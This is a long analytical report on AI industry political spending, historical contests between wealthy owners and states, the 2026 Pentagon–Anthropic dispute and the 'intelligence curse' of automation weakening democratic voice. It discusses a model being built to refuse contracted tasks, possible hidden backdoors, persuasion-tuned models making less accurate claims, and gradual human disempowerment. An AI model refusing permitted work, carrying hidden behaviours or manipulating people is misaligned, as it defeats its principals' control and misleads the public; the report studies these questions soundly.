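Leading the Future may still have gained something from its spending. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians that the industry will go after anyone who leads a push for regulation without consulting it. The campaign against Bores also drew protests from OpenAI employees, after which Brockman dropped a planned donation of $25 million.

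### Forty-one out of forty-eight

In November, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won their seats, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit reported the result. This record is weak evidence that the group's money won seats, because in the general election it mostly supported candidates in seats considered safe, as Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) point out in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*. If 36 of the 48 had a 98 percent chance of winning without help and the other 12 had an even chance, about 41 would have won anyway. Raising the chances of those 12 from 50 to 60 percent, a large effect, would have added only about one winner, while luck alone commonly moves the total by two.

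In a safe seat, the primary decides who goes to Congress, so money can still matter there. The group planned to spend on primaries in several safe Republican districts, and 25 of the first 28 candidates it backed won their primaries. But here too it often backed candidates who were already favourites. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026) describes two of the group's Senate candidates, in Louisiana and Oklahoma, as front-runners with President Trump's support. Measuring the money's effect would require comparing these candidates with similar ones who got none.

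Most of the riskier bets failed, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Republican senator Darline Graham lost in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points. Aaron Flint lost a Montana House seat that Republicans had considered reliable. Musk spent roughly $224 million in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races. Trump's own super PAC, MAGA Inc., spent $471 million in 2026 while his party lost nine Senate seats, according to Daily Kos' gleeful *Busted! In Midterm Aftermath, Trump's MAGA SuperPAC Is Almost Broke* (2026).

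The money may still have had an effect. Donors sent much of it late, to candidates who were already in danger in a very good year for Democrats, and some of those candidates might have lost by more without it. Public First's record of 10 winners among 17 candidates is also weak evidence of the effect of money, because the group may have chosen harder races than its rival, and it benefited from the swing to the Democrats.

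Press reports also disagree about the sums, usually because they count different committees.

| Item | Lower figure | Higher figure | Probable reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending for Bores | $15 million (NDTV Profit) | $19 million (Rogelberg) | The higher figure includes other groups that favour AI safety |
| Spending for Graham | Over $2 million (Daily Caller News Foundation) | $4.8 million (Miller and colleagues) | The lower figure covers one committee, the higher one two |
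| Spending by AI safety groups to late June | $20 million (CNBC) | Nearly $28 million (Rogelberg) | The lower figure covers Public First alone |

Federal Election Commission filings explain some of this. Leading the Future's main committee transferred $10 million each to two affiliates, Think Big and American Mission, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Think Big then spent over $8 million against Bores. Adding the transfers to the affiliates' spending counts the same money twice, as does adding donors' totals to the groups' totals. The result also depends on which groups count as the AI industry's. For example, Brockman gave $25 million to MAGA Inc. in 2025, according to *Trump-aligned MAGA Inc. super PAC enters 2026 with $300 million stockpile* (Singh, 2026).

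Sources still disagree about how much Anthropic gave to Public First Action, the non-profit at the centre of the Public First network. CNBC and Axios report $20 million, while Scripps News (2026) attributes half of the organisation's $80 million to Anthropic. A spokesman told CNBC that the group may use the $20 million only to educate the public about AI policy. The filings can't resolve the disagreement because Public First Action doesn't publish its donors. They show that it gave nearly $10 million to a super PAC that supported Bores, but not who had given it that money.

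### What the industry has got so far

Leading the Future's donors want Congress to override state AI laws, but Republicans there have tried several times and failed each time. In July, CNBC thought Congress was unlikely to pass any national AI law in 2026. Helping a candidate win doesn't guarantee their vote either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then publicly supported state rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the main beneficiaries of its spending, wants federal rules to make sure that AI develops carefully.

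Opponents of strict rules had their clearest success outside the elections. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, got the legislature to weaken the RAISE Act's reporting requirements and reduce its penalties before she signed it. Leading the Future supports the weaker version. Nobody has shown that money caused the changes, and Hochul had her own reason to seek them, which was to make the law resemble California's. But much lobbying is aimed at changing the details of a bill in ways like these, which few voters notice.

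It is also easier to block a bill than to pass one. A bill normally needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, a majority in the House and the president's signature, so an industry that is content without federal rules only has to block it at one of these stages.

The cryptocurrency industry is the best recent example of political spending followed by legislation. Its super PAC, Fairshake, spent about $200 million on the 2024 elections, according to CNBC, and Congress then passed a law on stablecoins, digital tokens that are meant to hold a fixed value. Few voters cared about stablecoins, but by November 2026 many cared about AI. AI had ranked only 29th among 39 issues in a June survey of voters' priorities, but in a November exit poll 56 percent of voters said AI and data centres were a major or crucial factor in their decision. The surveys asked different questions, so they don't measure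 a trend, but a politician who read the second would hesitate to please the AI industry. Miller and colleagues report that Fairshake, too, did badly in 2026.

### Which channels would cheap automated work widen?

Money most reliably buys access to policymakers, and lobbying seems to pay because small changes to a law can be worth a lot. Money's effect on votes is weak in general elections and stronger in primaries. Owning a news outlet changes what people hear and can change enough votes to decide a close election. Automated labour would affect these channels to different degrees, because some depend on work that machines can do and others on things machines can't copy.

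Lobbyists write briefings, draft amendments and track hundreds of bills at once. AI could do much of this cheaply, and as with automated lawyers, groups that can't afford such help today would gain most. AI can also write letters that appear to come from constituents. In an experiment published in 2023, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 32,000 emails to about 7,000 American state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early language model, wrote others. The response rate for GPT-3's emails was less than two percentage points lower than for the students' emails.

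However, a senator still has limited time. If every group can send her an excellent briefing and ten thousand letters, she needs another way to decide whom to hear, and she may choose people she knows or people who donate. Access, and the money that helps to buy it, could then become more valuable. She might also have AI read the briefings, which would help groups without connections if she trusted the summaries.

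Persuasion could change more. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), also led by Hackenburg, tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people and 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, but also made its claims less accurate.

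These results don't overturn the finding that campaigns hardly change votes in general elections. It is easier to change someone's opinion on an issue, or to get a donation, than to make a lifelong Democrat vote Republican. A campaign also has to get people to talk to its chatbot, and many of those willing to do so already agree with it. The first large effects might therefore come in primaries and referendums, where opinions are less settled. If both sides rent equally good systems, the richer side can still pay to reach more people.

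A company that runs a popular AI assistant already has people's attention. Many of OpenAI's users ask its models about the news. The company's executives could change how the models discuss a candidate or a law, much as Sinclair changed coverage at the stations it bought, and the change would reach every user at once. Journalists and rivals could test the models for bias, and users could switch to another assistant. But each user sees only their own conversations, so a slight change would be harder to notice than a new slant on the evening news.

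## When has wealth captured the state, and when has the state seized wealth?

Donors and lobbyists try to influence a government that still makes the final decision. Some rich people have gone further and taken over the government. There are also cases where a government has seized the wealth of rich people.

The political scientist Jeffrey Winters argues in *Oligarchy* (2011) that all very rich people have to defend their property against seizure and their income against taxes, and that their methods depend on who has the weapons. Medieval barons kept their own soldiers, while the merchants of Venice ruled together. Under Suharto's dictatorship in Indonesia, the rich depended on his protection. In the United States, the police and courts protect property so reliably that rich people have disarmed and instead spend their money on lawyers and lobbyists to lower their taxes. A billionaire who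 ignores politics may therefore have plenty of power that he doesn't need to use.

The contrary view is that the state has power over the wealthy because it protects their property. A billion dollars in shares is an entry in a register, and it has value only while courts and police enforce it. Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel argued in *The Myth of Ownership* (2002) that property doesn't exist before the laws that define it, including tax laws. They were writing about fair taxation, but their argument also suggests that wealth has limited power against a government willing to change or ignore those laws.

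In both views, owners need protection, but the views differ on who controls the protector. That seems to depend on who commands armed force, whether owners can move their wealth out of the state's reach, whether they act together, and whether the state needs them.

### Venice closes its council

Puga and Trefler, in *International Trade and Institutional Change*, trace how trade first opened Venetian politics and then closed it. The city's elected ruler, the Doge, was close to a hereditary monarch until 1032. From the second half of the tenth century, growing trade with Constantinople and the eastern Mediterranean made many more merchants rich. Endorsing one of the Doge's documents was a sign of standing, and the number of endorsers rose from 65 on a document of 960 to 128 on one of 982. About 59 percent of the endorsers came from families that no earlier Venetian document mentions. In 1032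 a silk merchant became Doge after a revolt, and Doges could no longer appoint their successors. In 1172 a mob killed a Doge whose naval expedition had failed, and the leading merchants set up a parliament, the Great Council. By 1192 the Doge could do almost nothing without a council's approval. The popular assembly also lost influence, so the merchants gained power at the expense of both the Doge and poorer Venetians.

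A contract called the colleganza let people without capital join in Venice's sea trade. Usually an investor who stayed at home supplied all the money and took three quarters of the profit, while the merchant who sailed took a quarter. In one surviving contract the investor put up 300 pounds of Venetian pennies, a huge sum for an ordinary Venetian. If the voyage doubled the money, as successful voyages often did, a merchant on the usual terms earned 75 pounds without investing any money of his own.

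Newcomers who made money this way began to win seats on the council. Puga and Trefler traced 8,178 members elected between 1261 and 1296 and found that the richest families were losing seats to families new to politics. Between 1297 and 1323 the richest families made membership hereditary, and by the early 1330s they had shut poorer families out of the most profitable trade. In Puga and Trefler's model, excluding all the newly rich would have risked a revolt, so the old families admitted those who were already rich, and the enlarged group kept out everyone who came later.

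Hundreds of surviving contracts suggest that the restrictions worked, since the colleganza became a privilege of the most powerful nobles after the closure. Puga and Trefler also used 6,959 noble marriages from 1400 to 1599 to map the alliances between families. The best-connected families dominated the convoys of state-sponsored galleys and had also dominated the council before 1297. This is good evidence that early power lasted, but weaker evidence that trade caused both the opening and the closure, because Venice is a single city and the model was built to explain its history. The nobility stayed in power until Napoleon's army arrived in 1797, which makes Venice one of the closest cases to lock-in in European history.

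### A company with an army

In 1600 Elizabeth I gave a group of London merchants a monopoly on English trade with Asia. Their East India Company defeated the ruler of Bengal in 1757, and from 1765 it collected the province's taxes, which paid for more soldiers. According to William Dalrymple's *The Anarchy* (2019), the company had nearly 200,000 soldiers by 1803, about twice as many as the British army.

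The Company's directors, however, lived in London, and its charter came from the state. In 1772 it ran out of money after a famine in Bengal and a banking crisis. Parliament lent it £1.4 million and began to regulate its rule in India. In 1783 the House of Lords, pressed by George III, rejected a bill that would have put the Company under commissioners chosen by Parliament. A law passed the next year gave ministers control of the Company's political decisions but left its trade and most appointments to the directors. Parliament ended the Company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and stopped it from trading altogether in 1833. It kept governing India until the Crown took over in 1858, the year after many of the Company's Indian soldiers rebelled.

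The East India Company never turned its army against Parliament. Its officers were British subjects with families and property at home, and the Royal Navy controlled the sea between India and Britain. Thousands of its European soldiers protested in 1859, but their complaint was that nobody had asked or paid them to change employers. The shareholders had little reason to resist either, since Parliament had guaranteed them 10.5 percent a year out of Indian taxes. The Company's weakness against Parliament did not protect the people of Bengal, who had no vote in Parliament or in the Company, so a firm can be weak against its own government and still have almost unchecked power over people abroad.

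### Russia's bankers and China's founders

In 1995 the Russian government, desperate for cash, borrowed from a few banks and pledged shares in state companies as security. It didn't repay the loans, and the banks ran auctions in which they or their associates bought the shares. Mikhail Khodorkovsky's bank acquired 78 percent of the oil company Yukos for about $310 million. By 2003 the company was worth more than $20 billion. The price had been low partly because buyers feared that a Communist president would take the companies back. To prevent this, the bankers used their money and television stations to support Boris Yeltsin's re-election in 1996. Two of them then received senior government posts.

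The alliance broke up the following year in a fight over a telephone company. Vladimir Putin, who became president in 2000, let the tycoons know that they could keep their companies if they stayed out of politics. Khodorkovsky financed opposition parties instead, and in October 2003 armed officers arrested him on his plane in Siberia. The state sent Yukos enormous tax bills and auctioned its main production unit to an unknown company, which the state oil company Rosneft bought within days. The tax case had some basis, because Yukos had sold its oil through shell companies in low-tax regions. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the penalties and the forced sale had violated the company's rights, but it found insufficient proof that the state had acted for political reasons.

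In October 2020 Jack Ma, who controlled the Chinese payments company Ant Group, accused the country's banks of thinking like pawnshops. Ten days later, two days before Ant's shares were due to start trading, the authorities stopped what would have been the largest share sale in history. Regulators also had a financial reason to intervene, because Ant arranged huge numbers of consumer loans but kept only about 2 percent of the lending on its own books, leaving its partner banks with most of the risk. Alibaba, the online retailer Ma had founded, paid a $2.8 billion fine in 2021, and Ma gave up control of Ant in 2023. The government also punished the taxi app Didi and banned private companies from making a profit by tutoring schoolchildren in core subjects. Ant and Alibaba survived, though, and in February 2025 Xi Jinping, worried about slow growth, invited Ma to a meeting with other entrepreneurs.

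### What decided the outcomes

| Case | Who commanded armed force? | Could owners keep their wealth out of reach? | Did they act together? | Did the state need them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venice, 1172–1323 | A republic that merchants increasingly ran | Partly, since much of it was at sea | Yes, after the newly rich joined | Yes, for ships and money |
| East India Company, 1773–1858 | The Company in India, the Crown in Britain | No, the charter and shares depended on British law | Often not | Less and less |
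| Russian bankers, 1995–96 | The state | No, the assets were in Russia | Yes, for one election | Yes, for cash and votes |
| Yukos, 2003–04 | The state | Money yes, oil fields no | No | No, Rosneft could pump the oil |
| Ant and Alibaba, 2020–23 | The Communist Party | Money partly, licences and users no | No | Yes, for growth and jobs |

The two Russian rows are the most useful comparison, because much stayed the same between them. In both 1995 and 2003, the state commanded the army and the police, and nobody could move the oil fields abroad. But by 2003 the bankers had fallen out, oil revenue had filled the treasury, and a popular president no longer needed their television stations to win. The state had the armed force to take Yukos all along, and it took the company once it no longer needed the owner. Putin also differed from Yeltsin in character and had the security services behind him,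 so the bankers' split and the state's reduced need for them may not explain all of the change.

States also seem to go less far against companies they need. Russia could break up Yukos because someone else could run its wells. China humbled Ma but kept his companies running, whose payment system and online shops much of the country used every day.

The East India Company's soldiers could conquer Bengal for the shareholders, but nobody expected them to fight the British government. A private army protects its owner against the state only if its soldiers will obey him in that fight.

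These cases fit Winters's account when owners were united and ran the government themselves, as in Venice. They fit the contrary view when owners relied on a government that could manage without them. We can't infer from these cases how often either happens, because they are famous for how much somebody won or lost.

### The Defense Department and Anthropic

In 2026 the American government tried to force Anthropic, a frontier AI developer, to change its terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts, which are mostly undisputed. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used a version of Claude made for national security work. Anthropic's terms allowed the Department to use it for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but not for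 mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department demanded the right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Amodei argued that existing law wasn't written for the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without human supervision. The Department answered that a private company shouldn't decide how the military fights. At a meeting on 24 February, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the Department. He gave the company three days. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Or he might instead treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel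 it to provide Claude without restrictions.

Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave departments that relied on them up to six months to do so. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic could have withstood losing the Department as a customer, because their main agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, about 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The ban on contractors was far more dangerous. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent compute to Anthropic and also sell services to the military, so the ban, taken literally, would have made them choose between Anthropic and the military.

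On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, without first giving it a chance to respond. She also found that Hegseth had gone beyond the law he relied on, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. Anthropic can't see what the Department asks a deployed model, and can't alter the model or shut it down. The government didn't act as if it much feared sabotage, either. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, his under secretary Emil Michael wrote to Amodei about a new contract: "I think we are very close here". In April, according to press reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency began using Mythos, Anthropic's new model. Lin left the Department free to buy its AI elsewhere.

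The government's case is stronger for the next model than for the one already installed, because Anthropic trains each replacement and could build new refusals into it. Michael also said in a court declaration that in December 2025 Anthropic had offered exceptions to its two restrictions, but only if the Department called for permission in real time. A commander could reasonably reject a weapon on those terms. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, Thayer (2026) complained that Lin gave too little weight to this kind of uncertainty.

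On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington largely agreed with the Department about a second designation, which Hegseth had made under a different law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that two of the three judges thought the Department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed. They accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

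Anthropic's lawyer had told the judges in May that a department can decline to buy a model it dislikes (Bloomberg Law, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). This is a good answer to the worry about the next model, since the Department could test that model and turn it down, but it is less complete when a contractor has built Claude into something the Department buys. The appeals court's ruling is much narrower than Hegseth's original announcement. It lets the Department remove Claude and keep contractors from using it in their work for the Department, but it doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

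Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

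### How strong are frontier developers against a government?

The American government commands all the armed force in its dispute with Anthropic, as the Russian government did in its dispute with Khodorkovsky in 2003. No court could stop the Russian government, but judges gave Anthropic partial protection. In April the appeals court declined to suspend the second designation while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judges interfering with military supplies during a war.

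Much of an AI developer's wealth is hard to move out of a government's reach. Someone could send a model's weights abroad in hours, but the data centres needed to run it for millions of customers would stay behind, where the police could seize them or the electricity company could cut off their power. The Defense Department also already had Claude running on its systems, and Anthropic couldn't switch it off. Seizing the ability to build the next model would be harder, because that depends on researchers who can resign. A developer that automated its research would lose this protection, since a government that took the data centre would also get the AI systems that do the research.

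The developers did not act together. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. However, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's record of the case lists briefs supporting Anthropic from trade associations and from OpenAI and Google employees acting in a personal capacity. Competitors may share an interest in the legal principle while still wanting the contract.

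Competition also reduces the state's need for any one developer, and Hegseth told Anthropic as much. If one company had a far better model than its rivals, it could bargain harder, but the government would also have more reason to take control of the company. Mythos was a small sign of this. Within weeks of the ban, officials were discussing with Anthropic how to use the model to protect important software.

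In 2026, an AI developer's position is closer to Ma's than to that of the Venetian merchants, with the important difference that the developer can win in court. A developer and a government could also help each other, as the East India Company and George III did in 1783, and such an alliance might be more dangerous to everyone else than a conflict between the two.

### Wealth that is also a weapon

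Oil can pay for soldiers, but a model that is good at finding flaws in software can be used directly in an attack. The same model can help to repair a hospital's computers or to break into an army's. Because their product can be used this way, frontier developers resemble the East India Company, which had its own army, more than the oil company Yukos. They have no soldiers, however, and automated soldiers are a separate matter.

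The comparison also shows why disarming a developer would be difficult. Parliament could take away the Company's trade in 1833 and leave it to govern, because trading and governing were different activities. A government can't easily remove a model's dangerous abilities and leave the commercial ones, because repairing code takes much the same skill as attacking it. It can restrict who gets access to the model or demand a copy for itself, but a copy would give the government the same abilities without taking them from the developer.

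An executive who used a model to attack his own government would still depend on data centres that soldiers could enter, and he would have to win before anyone cut the power. He could gain leverage more slowly and with less risk if the government came to rely on a model that only his company could replace or understand. Michael warned in his memorandum that Claude could be a "black box" with hidden biases or backdoors. The government has since conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other such model, so the warning applies equally to suppliers that accept all the Department's terms.

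## Do people lose political voice when their work is no longer needed?

Governments may be more careful with their people when they can't replace them, as they are with companies. A state that depends on taxes on wages and recruits its officials and soldiers from the population has practical reasons to keep people healthy, educated and fairly content. Drago and Laine fear that automation will remove these reasons. They call this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, in which countries rich in oil or minerals often have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies.

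### The intelligence curse

The argument starts with what a government earns from its people. In an invented example that ignores interest, a year of school costs the state $10,000 per pupil and raises the pupil's later wage by $4,000 a year. With a tax rate of 30 percent and 40 years of work, the state gets back $48,000. If machines do most of the work and the same year of school adds only $500 a year to the wage, the state gets back $6,000 and loses money on every pupil. Drago and Laine extend this reasoning to roads, courts and support for small businesses. They also apply it to the high salaries and free meals that programmers get because firms compete to hire them.

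One objection is that parents will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine reply that this wish won't keep a school open if the people who control the money gain nothing from funding it.

But rulers also look after people who can vote them out or revolt. Democracies pay for pensions and the care of severely disabled people, although the state will never get this money back in taxes. Drago and Laine expect votes and protest to lose force as well, because people without money struggle to make demands and because AI would help governments detect and defeat opposition. Their conclusion depends heavily on this expectation, because if votes kept their force, a government would still have to fund schools that lost money.

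Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. They think the curse will be taking hold when rich countries depend on AI companies about as much as these two depend on oil. That would be a useful warning, but Norway is one of the world's most democratic countries, so a high share of revenue from one source doesn't by itself show that people have lost their political voice.

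### A loss of influence that nobody plans

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose their influence without anyone wanting them to. People influence governments and economies on purpose, for example by voting or boycotting a company, but also because governments and economies can't work without them. A tax office needs clerks who come to work, and a police chief needs officers who obey. Kulveit and colleagues think that this second kind of influence may matter more, and that we overlook it because we have never seen a society without it.

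A ministry might start by letting AI draft its regulations because it is faster. The minister still signs them, but she relies on AI to tell her what the current law says and what the draft would change. When officials retire, the ministry doesn't replace them. Companies that keep human managers lose business to companies that don't, and governments fear falling behind foreign rivals in the same way. Each decision is reasonable and elections continue as before, but fewer and fewer people are in a position to refuse an order or even to understand it.

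The losses can also reinforce each other. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on changing laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a mild outcome, in which people live well but can't direct society, from a severe one, in which they can no longer afford land, energy or food. Drago and Laine worry mainly about the people who would own or govern the machines, but Kulveit and colleagues think those people may eventually lose control too, because they depend on systems they can't check.

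The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People notice what is happening to them, form movements and fight back. They may even act before the harm arrives, as depositors do when they withdraw their money because they expect a bank to fail. Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and answered that any law protecting human work would face constant pressure from companies and foreign competitors. Neither side has measurements, and Jedlička offers his historical parallels mainly as illustrations. He makes it hard to believe that people would lose their influence without resisting, but whether they succeeded would depend on how much leverage they still had when they began to resist.

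### What oil money does to dictatorships

Rentier states get most of their income from a resource and little from taxing their people's work, so they are the nearest thing to a test of whether people lose political voice when their work is no longer needed. Their rulers can keep taxes low, spend generously and pay the army well without asking the population for money. Ross (2013) reviewed the research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and found robust evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments survive.

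Haber and Menaldo (2009), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, disagreed. Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, so comparing countries can mislead. Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country over time, with data going back to 1800. Democracy declined as resource income grew in only 8 of 53 resource-dependent countries. It increased in 19, and the other 26 had no clear pattern.

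Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and found a flaw in this reasoning. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other countries became much more so. Similarly, patients who take a drug that slows recovery from flu still get better, and a doctor can see the harm only by comparing them with patients who didn't take it. The table gives the percentage chance that a country would become democratic in any one year.

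| Period | Less than $100 of oil per person | More than $100 | Less than $500 | More than $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.66 | 1.90 |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70 | 1.56 | 3.51 | 0.74 |

Before 1981, oil made almost no difference to whether a country became democratic. At the rates seen after that, a country with little or no oil would have had a 56 percent chance of becoming democratic over the 22 years from 1981 to 2002, compared with 29 percent for an oil producer and 15 percent for a country with more than $500 of oil per person.

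Andersen and Ross think the change came when governments seized control of oil profits. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies dominated the oil industry. One estimate puts governments' share of the profits at 50 percent in the early 1960s and 98 percent by 1974. The timing fits, but Andersen and Ross write that they can't prove the connection without better data on nationalisation.

If oil protects dictators, they should become weaker when it runs out. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examined 36 countries whose production had peaked and then fallen for at least a decade. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. That count exaggerates the effect, because many countries became more democratic in these decades for other reasons. Relative to the general trend among the 36, democracy scores rose by about 9 points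 on a 100-point scale within 15 years, and by about 13 points in countries that peaked after 1980. Government revenue fell, while protests and competition in elections increased, as the theory predicts. These countries still remained much less democratic than countries without oil.

These effects are moderate. In one of Andersen and Ross's models, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by 1 to 4.7 points out of 100 over five years, depending on whether they dated the turning point to 1980 or 1984. They calculate that oil explains about 4.5 percent of the changes in democracy within authoritarian oil states after 1984. These figures are probably too low, because their models also include democracies, where oil may have no such effect. But even if the effect were much larger, wars, leaders and neighbours could still matter more.

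### Oil in a democracy

Most people who worry about the intelligence curse live in democracies, where the evidence is more reassuring but much more limited. In *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, Masi and Ricciuti (2019) compared each of 12 countries with a weighted average of countries that had no large oil discoveries and whose democracy scores had previously followed a similar path. On average, democracy scores ended up 8 percent below the comparison. India and Colombia, which were already quite democratic, had no significant change.

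Masi and Ricciuti date the shock to the year a country's oil discoveries peaked, although Drago and Laine cite this study as evidence of what happens after a country discovers oil. Masi and Ricciuti's explanation also differs from the usual one. They think that rulers who expect fewer new oil fields try harder to keep rivals away from the remaining ones, and that democratic institutions can prevent this.

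When Norway found oil in 1969, it had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had an honest civil service. It put much of the income into a public fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen when Drago and Laine wrote. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom they quote, doubts that countries with weaker institutions could easily copy Norway's approach. Norway is an incomplete test of the intelligence curse, because most Norwegians kept working and paying taxes, so the state still needed them.

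Venezuela is a warning against relying on institutions alone. It had elected governments from 1958, and for decades political scientists considered it one of the most stable democracies in Latin America. Its democracy broke down after Hugo Chávez took office in 1999. However, the old parties had lost much of their support in the 1980s and 1990s, when oil prices were low, so unstable oil income was part of the problem.

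### Welfare without a vote

People can lose political voice even as their living conditions improve. *The Resource Curse Exorcised* (Smith, 2013) found that major resource discoveries since 1950 raised incomes and education and reduced infant deaths, but weakened democratic institutions.

But oil states differ greatly in how well they treat their people. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both were very poor in the early 1970s and later had similar resource income, slightly above $8,000 per person a year. Each country had a single ruler for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept most of the money.

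Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to rulers' fear of being overthrown. Rebels in Oman threatened to overthrow the government in the 1960s and 1970s, and the sultan used schools and clinics to draw support away from them. Across oil states, secondary school enrolment in the 15 years after such a threat began was 15 percentage points higher than in states that faced none. Separatist rebels had no similar effect, probably because better schools don't satisfy people who want their own country. Oil matters because it lets a ruler pay for both soldiers and clinics, while a poorer ruler has to choose between them.

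Eibl and Hertog expect the benefits to last, since taking them away could unite the opposition. Drago and Laine are less confident, because a ruler who provides clinics out of fear can close them when he is no longer afraid, and they expect AI to make revolts much easier to prevent. The evidence from Oman partly supports both views. The clinics outlived the rebellion, but the sultan could never be sure that another wouldn't follow.

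### How far does the comparison with oil hold?

Oil states still need people to run the wells, the ministries and the army, and those people can refuse to cooperate. AI might replace many of them, including soldiers and police, so the record of oil states may understate the danger. The recovery that followed falling oil production might not happen either, because AI doesn't run out. Data centres need new chips every few years, but a government that can afford the chips could fund itself from AI income indefinitely.

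Another difference makes AI less dangerous than oil, at least for a while. An oil state sells mostly to foreigners and doesn't need customers at home. AI companies sell largely to businesses that serve ordinary people, and Kulveit and colleagues note that consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the American economy. If wages collapsed, many of the AI companies' customers would lose their own customers. Drago and Laine answer that companies and rich owners could eventually trade among themselves. That is possible, but rich owners' spending would first have to grow enough to replace everyone else's.

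It also matters who receives the money. Oil had little effect on democracy while foreign companies kept most of the profits, and today private companies receive most of the income from AI. By this standard, a government that taxes AI companies lightly isn't a rentier state, however rich those companies are. It would become one if it nationalised them, or if wages shrank so much that nearly all its revenue came from taxing AI.

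Above all, most oil states were never established democracies. The research on oil is fairly good evidence that AI income could help existing dictatorships survive. It is much weaker evidence on whether Canada or Germany would stop being democratic, because the few democracies in these studies never stopped needing their people's work.

### Why did elites share power?

For established democracies, it may be more useful to ask why people got the vote, because Garfinkel's worry that automation could weaken democracy depends on the answer.

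The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that European elites gave poorer people the vote to prevent revolution. Money alone couldn't do this, because a promise to keep paying was worthless once the danger had passed. Suppose that a successful revolution would be worth 8 a year to each worker. Workers are able to revolt in one year out of four, and only in those years do the rulers pay them, at most 20 each. If they could revolt this year and took the money instead, each could expect

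20 + (19 × ¼ × 20) = 115

over twenty years, compared with 160 from a revolution. The workers therefore revolt unless the rulers give them something more lasting. The vote is more lasting, because it lets workers set taxes even in years when they are too weak to revolt.

By the same arithmetic, if workers could revolt in more than about 37 percent of years, the payments would be worth more to them than a revolution, and the rulers could buy peace without giving up any power. Acemoglu and Robinson use this reasoning to explain why Germany, with its strong socialist movement, built a welfare state before it became fully democratic. In this theory, people win the vote when they can threaten revolt now but expect to be weaker later. Workers who expect AI to replace them are in that position, so the theory implies that they should demand lasting guarantees while they can still strike.

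It also suggests a reason to worry about those guarantees. The vote was a credible promise partly because withdrawing it could have brought people back onto the streets. If governments no longer had to fear revolt, they could withdraw the vote more easily.

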